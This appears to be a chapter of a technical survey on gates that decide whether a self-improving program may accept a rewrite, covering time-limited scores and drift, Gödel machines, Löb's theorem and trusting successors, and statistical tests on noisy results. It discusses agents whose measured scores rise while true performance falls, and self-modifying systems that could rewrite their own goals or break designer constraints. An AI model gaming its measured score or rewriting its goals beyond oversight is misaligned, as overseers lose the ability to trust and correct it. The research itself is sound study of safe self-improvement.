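The searcher runs the incumbent for at most *T* steps and records its score. It then goes through the proposals one by one, skipping any that the generator doesn't finish in time. It runs each of the others for at most *T* steps and returns the first that scores higher than the incumbent. With limits of a million steps per test, ten million steps to write each proposal and 100 proposals, the whole search takes at most about 1.1 billion simulated steps.

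This searcher returns only programs whose time-limited score is higher than the incumbent's, and it always returns one if a proposal that arrived in time scores higher. Both properties are easy to prove because the searcher can compute the time-limited score. For the same reason, the 2012 gate is sound and complete for its own measured score. The limits may grow from round to round, as they do in the 2012 design, as long as the searcher can compute them beforehand.

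The program *q* is no longer a counterexample. If *q* finished within *T* steps, it would have to run the gate on itself in that time, and the gate would have to simulate *q* from start to finish. That simulation takes at least as many steps as *q* does, so *q* would take more steps than it takes, which is impossible. Therefore *q* runs past the limit, its time-limited score is 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

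Without a limit, though, *q* eventually prints 1, so it is still an improvement under the unlimited score, and the gate still does not recognise it. The limits restore the guarantees by changing what counts as an improvement.

A gate needs more assumptions to check programs that act in an environment. Moser and colleagues require a fixed number of moves, finitely many possible actions and observations, a limit on the computation for each move, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. The gate can then calculate the exact expected reward by going through every possible sequence of events. With ten possible observations after each of 20 moves, there are 10²⁰ sequences, so a real gate would have to rely on a sample. If the rewards can be arbitrary real numbers, the gate may be unable to compare even two exact scores, because no procedure can always tell whether two such numbers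 are equal. It could still accept a candidate whenever an approximation shows that the candidate leads by some minimum margin, but it would miss smaller gains.

### How the true score can fall while the measured score rises

The restored guarantees cover one round at a time. Over several rounds, the true score can fall even though every accepted change raises the measured score. Moser and colleagues show that this problem, called drift, can happen even when the gate makes no mistakes as judged by the time-limited score.

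In this example, a program attempts four tasks. Its true score is the number it would answer correctly with no step limit, and its measured score counts only the correct answers it gives within *T* steps. In the table, "fast" means a correct answer within the limit and "slow" means a correct answer just after it.

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
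| p₀ | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 4 |
| p₁ | fast | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| p₂ | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |

Between p₀ and p₁, the program becomes faster on task 1 and stops solving task 4. The gate registers the gain on task 1 but not the loss on task 4, because p₀'s answer to task 4 came too late to count. The same exchange happens between p₁ and p₂. With 100 tasks, this pattern allows 50 accepted changes in a row, which raise the measured score from 0 to 50 and lower the true score from 100 to 50.

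A time limit is enough to cause this, even though none of these programs refers to itself or exploits a mistake in the scorer. In the same way, a coding agent with ten minutes per task might replace a slow method that works on many kinds of problem with a quick one that works on few.

This drift can't go on indefinitely. An answer that is correct within the limit is also correct without it, so the true score is never lower than the measured score. Suppose an incumbent solves 60 of 100 tasks within the limit and another ten if it has more time. After one accepted change, the measured score is at least 61, so the true score can't fall below 61. The true score can fall only if slow answers are lost, and p₀ is an extreme case because all its answers are slow. This guarantee doesn't hold if the scorer is faulty, since it may count wrong answers as correct.

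Whether the lost answers matter also depends on the designers. In jacobt's design, late answers are worth nothing by definition, and by that standard p₂ is the best of the three versions.

### Re-testing with a larger limit

Moser and colleagues recommend keeping a small limit for ordinary rounds and occasionally re-testing with a larger one. If the larger limit leaves time for the slow answers, the three versions in the table score 4, 3 and 2, which reveals the decline. If every test uses its full limit and each round tests one candidate, a re-test with 100 times the limit after every 100 rounds doubles the number of steps used for testing.

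However, a program that gives its correct answers only after the larger limit can still lose them without affecting the re-test. The same table describes this case if *T* stands for the larger limit. Moser and colleagues also leave open how fast drift can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule of re-tests.

Even after finding the loss, the loop can undo it only if it has kept an earlier version. If it then goes back to p₀ and uses the same gate, the gate will accept p₁ again the next time p₁ comes up. It might be better to run the longer test on each candidate that passes the short one, just before accepting it. This needn't take much more computation, because most candidates fail the short test. At AIDE²'s acceptance rate of seven in 99, a final test with ten times the short test's limit would add about 70% to the computation used for testing.

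Allowing more time does not fix errors that have other causes. A subset-sum answer that repeats a number earns full marks under any time limit. A program can also lose a skill that no test problem requires, and its score will not change however long it runs.

### Worst cases and ordinary programs

All present-day coding agents work with limited time and a limited number of proposals, so the third theorem describes their situation better than the first two. A program like *q* is unlikely to make them fail, and the gap between their measured and true scores is a much more practical concern.

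The first theorem also doesn't establish how often a gate fails, only that every gate gets some pair of programs wrong. Moser and colleagues stress that useful gates and real self-improvement remain possible. Similarly, many cases of the halting problem are easy, even though it is unsolvable in general.

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that for one common type of Turing machine, a fast procedure can correctly decide whether almost all programs halt. The share it can handle approaches 100% as the programs get larger. The procedure works because this machine's tape has a left end, and the head of a machine with random instructions nearly always runs off it before doing anything interesting. The proof doesn't work for a tape that is endless in both directions. Hamkins and Miasnikov warn against reading much into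 such results, since by a similar count almost every C++ program would be trivial because it contains a syntax error. We can infer little from this result about the candidates in a self-improvement loop, because they are not random strings.

Human-written programs are more informative. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition and asked whether each one always terminates. They graded the answers with the F1 score, which drops with missed cases and false alarms and is 1 when there are none. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.98 on the programs that terminate and 0.97 on those that may not.

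These results may overstate how well a gate would work in practice. The competition uses programs whose correct answers are on record, which probably excludes some of the hardest cases, and nobody chose the programs to fool GPT-5. A self-improvement loop keeps every change its gate accepts, including those accepted by mistake, and later changes build on them.

When a model judged that a program could run forever, Sultan and colleagues also required it to describe an endless path through the program in a form that a verification tool could check. GPT-5's description passed the check in only 41% of the cases where its judgement was right. A gate that required a verified path would have rejected most of these correct judgements.

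## Rewriting only after a proof

A gate can require a proof that each candidate is an improvement. Such a gate is sound if the proofs start from true assumptions, but it rejects every improvement that nobody can prove. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design of this kind. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

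### The axioms and the proof searcher

The machine runs two programs side by side. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now is better than not making it.

A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. The axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what resources it uses, which inputs count as reward and how the environment may respond. They also include ordinary mathematics, the machine's own initial code, and a utility function, which defines the goal formally, for example as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. Under one sample axiom, the total reward goes up by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The axioms can include the machine's own code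 without circularity, for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

The searcher can extend a proof only through a few instructions, which add an axiom or apply a rule, so every step is valid. One instruction reads part of the machine's memory and adds what it finds as a theorem. This saves work, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

The searcher shares its time among all possible proof-writing programs, much as Levin's search does. It stops when a proof ends in the target theorem:

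$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) \;>\; u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1)$$

Here *u* is the utility function. The time *t*₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. If the check finishes before *t*₁, the machine waits until *t*₁ and then runs the rewrite.

### Why the rule is not greedy

If the machine doesn't switch, its searcher keeps looking and may find a better rewrite later. The right-hand side of the target theorem includes the value of that later rewrite, so a proof of the theorem shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states this result.

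Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour, and a candidate program would earn 11. If the machine waits, in ten hours its searcher will find a program that earns 15 points an hour, so waiting earns 100 + 14,850 = 14,950 points. If the candidate keeps the searcher and finds the same program at the same time, switching earns 110 + 14,850 = 14,960 points, so the machine should switch. If the candidate has no searcher, it earns 11 points an hour to the end, or 11,000 in total, so the machine should wait. The greedy rule would accept the candidate in both cases because 11 is more than 10. In the 2012 design, a fast specialist could therefore replace a general searcher and end all progress.

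A Gödel machine may still delete its searcher if it can prove that doing so increases its expected reward. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible.

Despite the word "globally" in its name, the theorem shows only that the chosen rewrite is better than waiting for whatever this particular searcher would find in the time left. It doesn't rule out a far better program that the searcher would never reach. The theorem also measures "better" by the formal utility function, which may not capture what the designers want.

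Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. But consistent axioms can still lead to false conclusions, so the guarantee holds in the real world only if the axioms are true. For example, the axiom that a certain lever always gives a reward may be consistent with all the others and still be false. The machine could then prove that it should spend its lifetime pressing the lever, and get no reward.

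Proof has an advantage over testing when the goal is to collect reward over a whole lifetime, because fully testing one candidate rewrite would use up that lifetime. A proof can show beforehand whether rewriting is better than not rewriting, without needing the exact value of either.

### How long the first proof takes

As in Levin's search, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the program. With 50 equally likely instructions, finding a proof-writing program of 20 instructions would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years at a billion steps per second, even if the program ran for a single step.

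Schmidhuber writes that the constant factors in Levin's and Hutter's methods are typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He stresses that a Gödel machine, unlike those methods, can reduce such factors by rewriting its own searcher. But it has to find the first useful proof with its initial searcher.

Small rewrites may be easier to justify than large ones. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8:00 in the evening, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent doesn't have time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it will go hungry unless it leaves now. It changes its code so that it leaves immediately, and works out the details later.

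### Improvements that have no proof

*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that a gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. A program can list all the provable ones by going through every possible text in order of length, keeping the valid proofs of improvement, and printing the incumbent and candidate from each.

No program can list all the true improvements, even for the simple score from the impossibility proof, which is 1 for programs that print 1 and 0 for all others. Suppose one could, and take a candidate that scores 1. It improves on exactly the incumbents that score 0, so the list would eventually pair it with each of them. We could then find any program's score by running the program while watching the list, until either the program printed 1 or the list paired it with the candidate. This would decide a version of the halting problem, which is impossible.

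The provable improvements are therefore only some of the true ones. Infinitely many true improvements have no proof, because if only finitely many lacked one, a programmer could add them by hand to the provable ones and get a complete list, which can't exist.

With this score, the missing proofs all concern the incumbent. A record of the candidate's run proves that it prints 1, but it is hard to prove that an incumbent that has run for a long time without printing 1 never will. For more demanding goals, such as correct answers to every possible input, there may also be no proof of the candidate's merits. The argument doesn't show how valuable the missed improvements are.

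Schmidhuber accepts this limit and replies that humans can't do much either when a rewrite can't be proved useful. That would be a good answer if humans also waited for proofs, but engineers adopt most software changes because those changes passed some tests. Srikanth and colleagues' AIDE² likewise accepted all its rewrites based on a test score.

### Löb's theorem

Some changes that look obviously safe are also hard to prove safe. The most important case is a successor that uses the same proof system as the program that creates it. The difficulty comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

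Let *T* be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and *P* any statement. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* proves *P*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove the statement.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be the sentence "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*", and assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*".

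1. If *T* proves *L*, it also proves that it does so, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
2. From *L* and the fact that *T* proves *L*, *T* can derive *P*. So if *T* proves *L*, it proves *P*.
3. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself. Together with the assumption, this lets *T* prove "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*".
4. That statement is *L*. So *T* does prove *L*, and by step 2 it proves *P*.

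*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. If a system could prove the seemingly safe claim that the hypothesis is true if it has a proof, the system could also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not it was true.

### Trusting a successor

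Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a self-modifying agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component called the suggester. The suggester may propose another action, with a proof in *T* that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and, if it is invalid, takes the default action.

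Suppose the suggester proposes creating a successor of the same design. Humans who trust *T* would accept this at once, because the successor will depart from its own default only if it has a proof in *T* that this does no harm, and whatever *T* proves is true. But the agent has to make this argument inside *T*, and *T* can't prove that whatever it proves is true.

Adding this claim to *T* as an axiom would let it prove every statement, by Löb's theorem. Without the axiom, the argument fails and the agent can't approve even a successor almost identical to itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

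Fallenstein and Soares note that their agent becomes essentially a Gödel machine if it keeps using the same procedure by default. Schmidhuber answers worries about later, destructive rewrites by arguing that a proof of the target theorem already covers all of them. That is correct if such a proof exists, but Löb's theorem blocks the most natural way of finding one. The same obstacle may affect even Schmidhuber's example of an easy case, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. A faster searcher makes later rewrites sooner, which is good only if those rewrites are good, and the obvious reason to think they are is that the searcher will have proved it.

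The obstacle also prevents a mistake. Imagine an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. If the agent trusts its own future reasoning, it can argue that it need not press the button now, because at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. The same argument works at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses a standard system such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can't complete the argument, so it presses the button.

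### Chocolate and successors

An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors like itself, which can do the same in turn. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post, reduces the problem to two questions. A program X must say whether it would like some chocolate and, when shown the source code of another program Y, whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, as does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. The model ignores the time that proof search takes by letting X look up whether Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves any given statement.

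Some winning programs are easy to write. One accepts chocolate and rejects every successor, so it never changes. Another accepts only exact copies of itself as successors, so it would reject a copy with one altered comment. A third accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y is a winner. This program would reject itself, because PA could prove it a winner only by proving that every program PA proves to be a winner is one, which PA cannot do.

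In the next attempt, X accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, since the statement is trivial when Y is X. But it also accepts every other program, including those that refuse chocolate. Let *A* be the statement "X accepts Y". If *A* is true, then by the definition of a winner, X can be a winner only if Y is one. So *A* implies the statement X needs a proof of. If PA proves *A*, it also proves that statement, so X accepts Y and *A* is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves *A*, then *A*". By Löb's theorem, PA proves *A* for every Y.

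The post's solution is to count steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X.

X accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If PA proves only true statements, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. Then those successors can't lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on for any number of steps. X is therefore a winner. It also accepts itself, because no program can lose in fewer steps than itself.

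The new rule requires a proof that Y can't lose in three steps. The argument that defeated the earlier rule doesn't give such a proof, because if X accepts Y and X can't lose in three steps, it follows only that Y can't lose in two.

In the comments, the post's author adds a rule Wei proposed, under which X accepts Y if PA proves both that Y says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts only successors X would accept. The drawback is that a successor can never accept a program its predecessor would have rejected. The author found a program that the step-counting rule accepts but Wei's rule doesn't.

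Like the Gödel machine's target theorem, both rules compare the successor with the current program instead of proving it safe outright. But the two rules only prevent decline, and nothing in the model measures whether a successor is better.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ add to *T*ₙ the axiom that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, but after seven rewrites its descendant uses *T*₀ and can't approve another successor this way. Fallenstein and Soares don't consider this satisfactory.

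They find another result more promising. There is an infinite sequence of proof systems, all of which prove only true statements, in which each system can trust the next one about claims that some property, which a program can check, holds at every time. "The AI does not destroy the world up to time *t*", for every *t*, is such a claim if the environment is computable. An agent can use this sequence to approve rewrites without end. The claim that someone will eventually press the button doesn't have this form, so this kind of trust doesn't bring back the procrastination paradox.

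Expected utility fits this form if later rewards count for less and less, because events after a late enough time can then make only a tiny difference. The agent must also be able to prove some basic facts about its environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that environments described by a certain type of causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, meet this requirement.

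*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) instead lets the successor think but not act. The original agent judges each action separately, so it never has to declare all the successor's future judgements correct in advance. For a self-modifying program, this could mean that it can't rewrite some of its code, and so can never improve that part.

Another option is to weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to three assumptions of standard theories of knowledge and belief: an agent knows whatever the logic proves, knows what follows from what it knows, and, when it knows something, knows that it knows it. Together with self-referring sentences, these assumptions make the usual logics inconsistent. The paper offers two logics that avoid the problem. Any such logic must drop or restrict at least one of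 the assumptions, though each seems reasonable by itself.

Löb's theorem is about proof, so an agent that deals only in probabilities may escape it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who didn't show that such agents can tile. They sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system designed to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

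### Proofs with a length limit

If improvement is defined within a step limit, a proof requirement can again accept every improving rewrite and no others. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't similarly allow a program to trust its own proof system.

Critch studies this through the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game for two players. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. The players are programs that can read each other's code. One, called FairBot, searches all proofs of up to *k* characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

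When two FairBots meet and *k* is large enough, both find a proof and cooperate. One would expect both searches to fail, because each program seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Write □ₙ*p* for "*p* has a proof of at most *n* characters", and let *f*(*k*) be a limit that grows fast enough with *k*. Then

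$$\vdash \forall k:\; \Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \vdash \forall k > \hat{k}:\; p(k)$$

where ⊢ means "the system proves" and *k̂* is some fixed number. For the FairBots, *p*(*k*) says that both cooperate. Their code guarantees that they do if a short enough proof exists, so the left-hand side holds, and the right-hand side follows.

Critch's theorem helps the FairBots but causes a problem for a program that has to approve its successor. If the program had one general argument that the successor's proofs are right whatever their length limit, it could use the theorem to prove the conclusions of those proofs directly for every large enough limit, even the false conclusions.

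For a given statement and a given limit on proof length, the program can always check every text up to that length to establish that any proof within the limit would be right. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ texts of 100 characters. A cleverer argument may be shorter than this check, but the program needs a new one each time the limit grows.

### What AI theorem provers change

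Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) presented a working system called AERA that builds up its own program from a small initial seed. Schmidhuber co-authored the paper ten years after proposing the Gödel machine. A prototype of AERA learned to hold real-time conversations with people by observing them. AERA adds components it has learned and discards those that perform poorly, so it relies on experience where a Gödel machine would need a proof. It also can't rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because its designers feared that it might then break the constraints they had set. A Gödel machine may rewrite even its utility function if it can prove that the change is good according to the old one.

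In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write full proofs, and newer systems are stronger still. These results greatly weaken an objection included in Schmidhuber's answers to common questions, that AI systems can't prove difficult theorems without human help at the crucial points. A modern prover would search for proofs far more effectively than a method that tries every possible program.

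Rewriting only after a proof helps most when the benefit of a rewrite follows from the code alone. A prover might show that a new subroutine always gives the same outputs as the old one in fewer steps, and a proof checker could confirm it. Even ordinary code can be hard to reason about, though. GPT-5, for instance, often couldn't justify its correct answers about whether a program would halt. Newer models will probably do better, but no model can find a proof if Löb's theorem rules it out.

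A better prover also doesn't supply true axioms. To prove that a change to its scaffold will raise its success rate, a coding agent needs axioms about how its model will respond to the new instructions. The model's weights determine this, at least for a given random seed, so in principle they could serve as axioms. In practice, a proof about tasks the agent hasn't seen would involve billions of numbers whose role nobody understands.

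The agent would also need axioms about which tasks users will give it and what they will count as success. No prover can derive these axioms from the code. If people get them wrong, the agent can find a valid proof for a harmful rewrite, and the proof checker will accept it because it checks only the steps, not the axioms.

Even the axioms about the hardware are only approximately true, since real computers make errors. Schmidhuber therefore suggests that a realistic Gödel machine would prove statements that hold with some probability. For a coding agent, most of these probabilities have to come from test results. Statistical Gödel Machines replaces the proof with a statistical test of such results.

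## Accepting changes on noisy test results

The greedy rule's guarantees fail when scores are noisy, as they usually are for coding agents. A language model's output is partly random, so an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A deterministic program can also get a different score if it is tested on different tasks. Because of this noise, the greedy rule accepts some changes that have no effect on performance and some that make it worse.

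### Lucky winners

Suppose the incumbent and ten candidates all have a true success rate of 50% on some kind of task. The loop tests each candidate on 60 tasks, about as many as the Darwin Gödel Machine uses for many of its agents. Each candidate solves 30 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. The highest of the ten results is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 36 tasks. The best-scoring candidate will therefore appear to solve 60% of tasks, and the loop will record a gain of ten percentage points although nothing has improved. This selection effect occurs because choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours the luckiest candidate.

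If all ten candidates truly solved only 45%, the highest measured score would still be about 55%. The greedy rule would then accept a five-point regression as a five-point gain.

If the loop retests an incumbent that won by luck, the incumbent's measured score falls back to about 50% on average. An equally good candidate then has a 46% chance of beating it on 60 new tasks, and a candidate that is five percentage points worse has a 26% chance. Versions can also replace each other in a cycle, which can't happen with exact scores.

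If the loop keeps the old score of 60% instead, the recorded score can't fall, but that lucky score is too hard to beat. A candidate that truly solves 55% of tasks is a real improvement, but it would have to solve at least 37 of the 60 tasks to be accepted. It has only an 18% chance of doing that, so the loop would usually reject it.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares greedy acceptance to p-hacking, which means testing many ideas on one dataset and reporting those that happen to look significant. In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote the instruction that small Qwen models followed to solve school mathematics problems. The greedy rule judged every rewrite on the same 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, it accepted 13 to 21 rewrites per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no gain on a separate set of 120 problems. The most fragile model ended 4.9 points worse than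 it started.

### A second test on fresh tasks

The loop can remove the selection effect by retesting the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) bases its acceptance gate on this idea, in a design revised in 2026. The loop can find and screen candidates by any method. Once it has picked one, it freezes the candidate, the incumbent and the scoring rule, then runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks. Each task counts as a win if only the candidate solves it, a loss if only the incumbent does, and a tie otherwise. Using the same tasks for both versions keeps an easy or hard draw from favouring either.

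A lucky candidate can still pass a fresh test, so the gate needs an error allowance, the highest acceptable probability of accepting a candidate that is not an improvement. With an allowance of 5% at every attempt, 100 useless candidates could produce five wrong acceptances on average. Wu and colleagues instead divide one total allowance, δ, among all attempts. Attempt number *k* gets

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

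Attempt *k* gets an allowance of δ/[*k*(*k*+1)], so if δ is 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Because 1/[*k*(*k*+1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k*+1), the allowances never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are. A failed or interrupted attempt also uses up its allowance, so the loop can't keep retrying with the larger early allowances.

The main theorem bounds the probability of even one wrong acceptance in the loop's whole lifetime:

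$$P(\text{the gate ever accepts a non-improvement}) \;\le\; \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \dots \;\le\; \delta$$

At attempt *k*, the gate accepts a non-improvement with probability at most αₖ, so by the union bound, the probability that it ever accepts one is at most the sum of the αₖ. The attempts don't have to be independent, so the loop may use earlier results to choose later candidates.

This restores a weaker form of the greedy rule's guarantee. With at least 95% probability, every accepted change raises the expected score, which is the average the scorer would return over all tasks of the chosen kind. The scorer and the kind of task must stay the same, and any flaw in the scorer also affects the expected score. Unlike a Gödel machine, the gate compares only the two versions' scores, so it would still accept a fast specialist that can't write a successor.

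### A test that can stop early

An ordinary statistical test requires the number of samples to be fixed in advance. If the gate checks after every result and stops the first time the test passes, a change is more likely to pass by luck. A betting test avoids this problem, so the gate can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money. In every paired test, it bets a fixed share of its money on the candidate. If the share is one half, a win multiplies the money by 1.5, a loss multiplies it by 0.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected amount never exceeds one unit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α units is then at most α, no matter when the gate checks. At the first attempt, α is 2.5%, so the gate accepts the candidate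 once the money reaches 40 units, which takes at least ten wins. At the tenth attempt, α is smaller and the threshold is 2,200 units, which takes at least 19 wins.

Betting a badly chosen share of the money on each test can hide a real improvement. If the gate bets one fifth of its money each time, a win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. A candidate that wins 55 of 100 tests and loses 45 is probably better than the incumbent, but the gate ends with 0.99 units, slightly less than the 1 unit it started with.

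ZayxShawn uses the same test with a fixed 5% allowance for each candidate, so the guarantee covers single decisions, not a whole run. In another experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful line, and removing it was known to be a large improvement. The greedy rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of these were not improvements. The betting test accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer test problems. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did equally well on accuracy, so most of the benefit probably came from requiring strong evidence. When the planted line was less harmful, the greedy rule gained 18 points and the betting test gained 14, because the betting test's stricter standard sometimes made it miss the real improvement.

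### How many tests a five-point gain needs

For a simpler test with a fixed number of samples, Wu and colleagues give a formula for a number of paired tests that is always enough. If the true gain is μ and the gate should accept the candidate with a probability of at least 1 − β, it needs

$$n \;>\; \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

For a gain of five points, μ is 0.05. With an 80% chance of acceptance and a total allowance of 5%, the formula gives about 8,140 paired tests at the first attempt, 13,080 at the tenth and 18,150 at the hundredth. The size of the gain matters much more than the number of attempts, since a one-point gain takes 25 times as many tests, or over 200,000 at the first attempt.

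Each paired test runs two agents. If each run takes ten minutes, judging one candidate on 8,140 pairs takes about 2,700 hours of computation.

A better test can need far fewer samples than the formula gives. Suppose the candidate alone solves 10% of the tasks, the incumbent alone solves 5%, and the two agree on the rest, so the gain is again five points. An exact binomial test uses only the disagreements and calculates how often coin tosses would produce at least as many wins for the candidate. By a rough calculation, it needs about 500 pairs at the first attempt and twice that at the tenth, which is still a lot for a coding agent but feasible.

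### Runs with and without the gate

Wu and colleagues first tried their gate on a program that approximates the areas under 36 curves by cutting each area into slices. Each candidate changed only the number of slices, and a curve counted as solved if the error was at most 0.001. Because there were few possible settings, they could calculate every version's exact score and identify every change the gate wrongly accepted.

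In 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds each, a screening-only loop accepted any candidate that was ahead after eight paired tests, while a gated loop used those eight tests only to decide which candidates would get a fresh test. The screening-only loop accepted at least one change that made the program worse in 76.5% of its runs, and only improvements in the rest. The gated loop accepted only improvements in all of its runs. The gated runs ended with 77.66% of the curves solved, compared with 75.82% without the gate, but used about 8.9 times as many tests.

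A gate with a constant 5% allowance did just as well here. It also made no wrong acceptances and ended at 77.68%, and it used slightly fewer tests. When a curve counted as solved only if its error was at most 0.0001, even screening alone made no mistakes. All three loops then ended at 60.96%, and the gates only added extra testing.

In a second set of simulations, with invented gains and losses, the shared allowance slowed progress. When no candidate could gain more than 0.10, the constant 5% gate accepted 1.30 real improvements per run, while the gate with the shared allowance accepted 0.32 and its final score was about a quarter as high. The shared allowance also reduced the share of runs with any wrong acceptance from 3.95% to 0.15%. The constant gate accepted a harmful change in only one of the 2,000 runs, so nearly all the errors the shared allowance avoided were changes with no effect.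 A designer worried mainly about regressions would therefore have given up most of the progress for very little added protection.

In the last experiment, the loop changed the weights of an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. A fixed procedure, not the model itself, proposed the changes. It trained three copies of the current model at different learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the weights, and picked the copy that did best on a set of development images.

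At the first attempt, the chosen copy was 11.7 points ahead of the current model on the development images. In 25,000 random draws from another set of images, only the copy was right 3,941 times and only the current model was right 954 times, so the gate accepted the copy. At the second attempt, the new copy was 0.43 points ahead on the development images, so a greedy rule using those images would have accepted it. In fresh draws, however, only the copy was right 401 times and only the current model was right 405 times, so the gate rejected the copy. On a third set of images, the rejected copy was only 0.04 points ahead. The run shows that a gated loop can adopt a change and build on it, but two attempts provide almost no information about long-run error rates.

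### Why accepted changes may have to stop

Because the allowance shrinks with each attempt, a gate with a fixed limit on tests eventually becomes impossible to pass. Suppose the gate starts with one unit of money, bets half of what it has on each test, and runs at most 20 paired tests per attempt. Twenty straight wins would bring it to 3,325 units. With a total allowance of 5%, passing requires 3,120 units at the twelfth attempt and 3,640 at the thirteenth, so from the thirteenth attempt on, even a candidate that wins every test fails.

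Wu and colleagues prove a more general result, which also covers gates whose chance of accepting a candidate shrinks without ever reaching zero. It requires a fixed number *C* such that no possible set of test results is more than *C* times as likely with a real improvement as with a change that has no effect. If the gate accepts a change with no effect with a probability of at most α*ₖ*, it then accepts a real improvement with a probability of at most *C*α*ₖ*. Adding up over all attempts gives

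$$E[\text{number of accepted changes}] \;\le\; C\,\delta$$

This is finite, so the probability of accepting infinitely many changes is zero, even if the loop keeps finding real improvements forever.

If every test is a win or a loss and each attempt has at most *N* tests, *C* can be 2^*N*. The second set of simulations allowed 512 tests, which makes the bound about 10^153, far too large to predict when a real loop would stop. The result also doesn't apply if the number of tests can grow without limit. This growth can be slow, since under the sample-size formula the hundredth attempt needs only a little over twice as many tests as the first. Resetting the allowance would also let the loop continue, but the lifetime guarantee would no longer hold.

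### Stricter gates in coding agents

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, adapts this gate for an agent that edits its own scaffold. "Anytime-valid" means that the error guarantee holds no matter when the loop stops testing, as in a betting test. Sengupta also subtracts a correction from the measured gain, because an accepted edit can change the data later used to judge the agent. Each statistical tool has a published proof, but Sengupta leaves open whether combining them is safe when the agent produces its own candidates and data.

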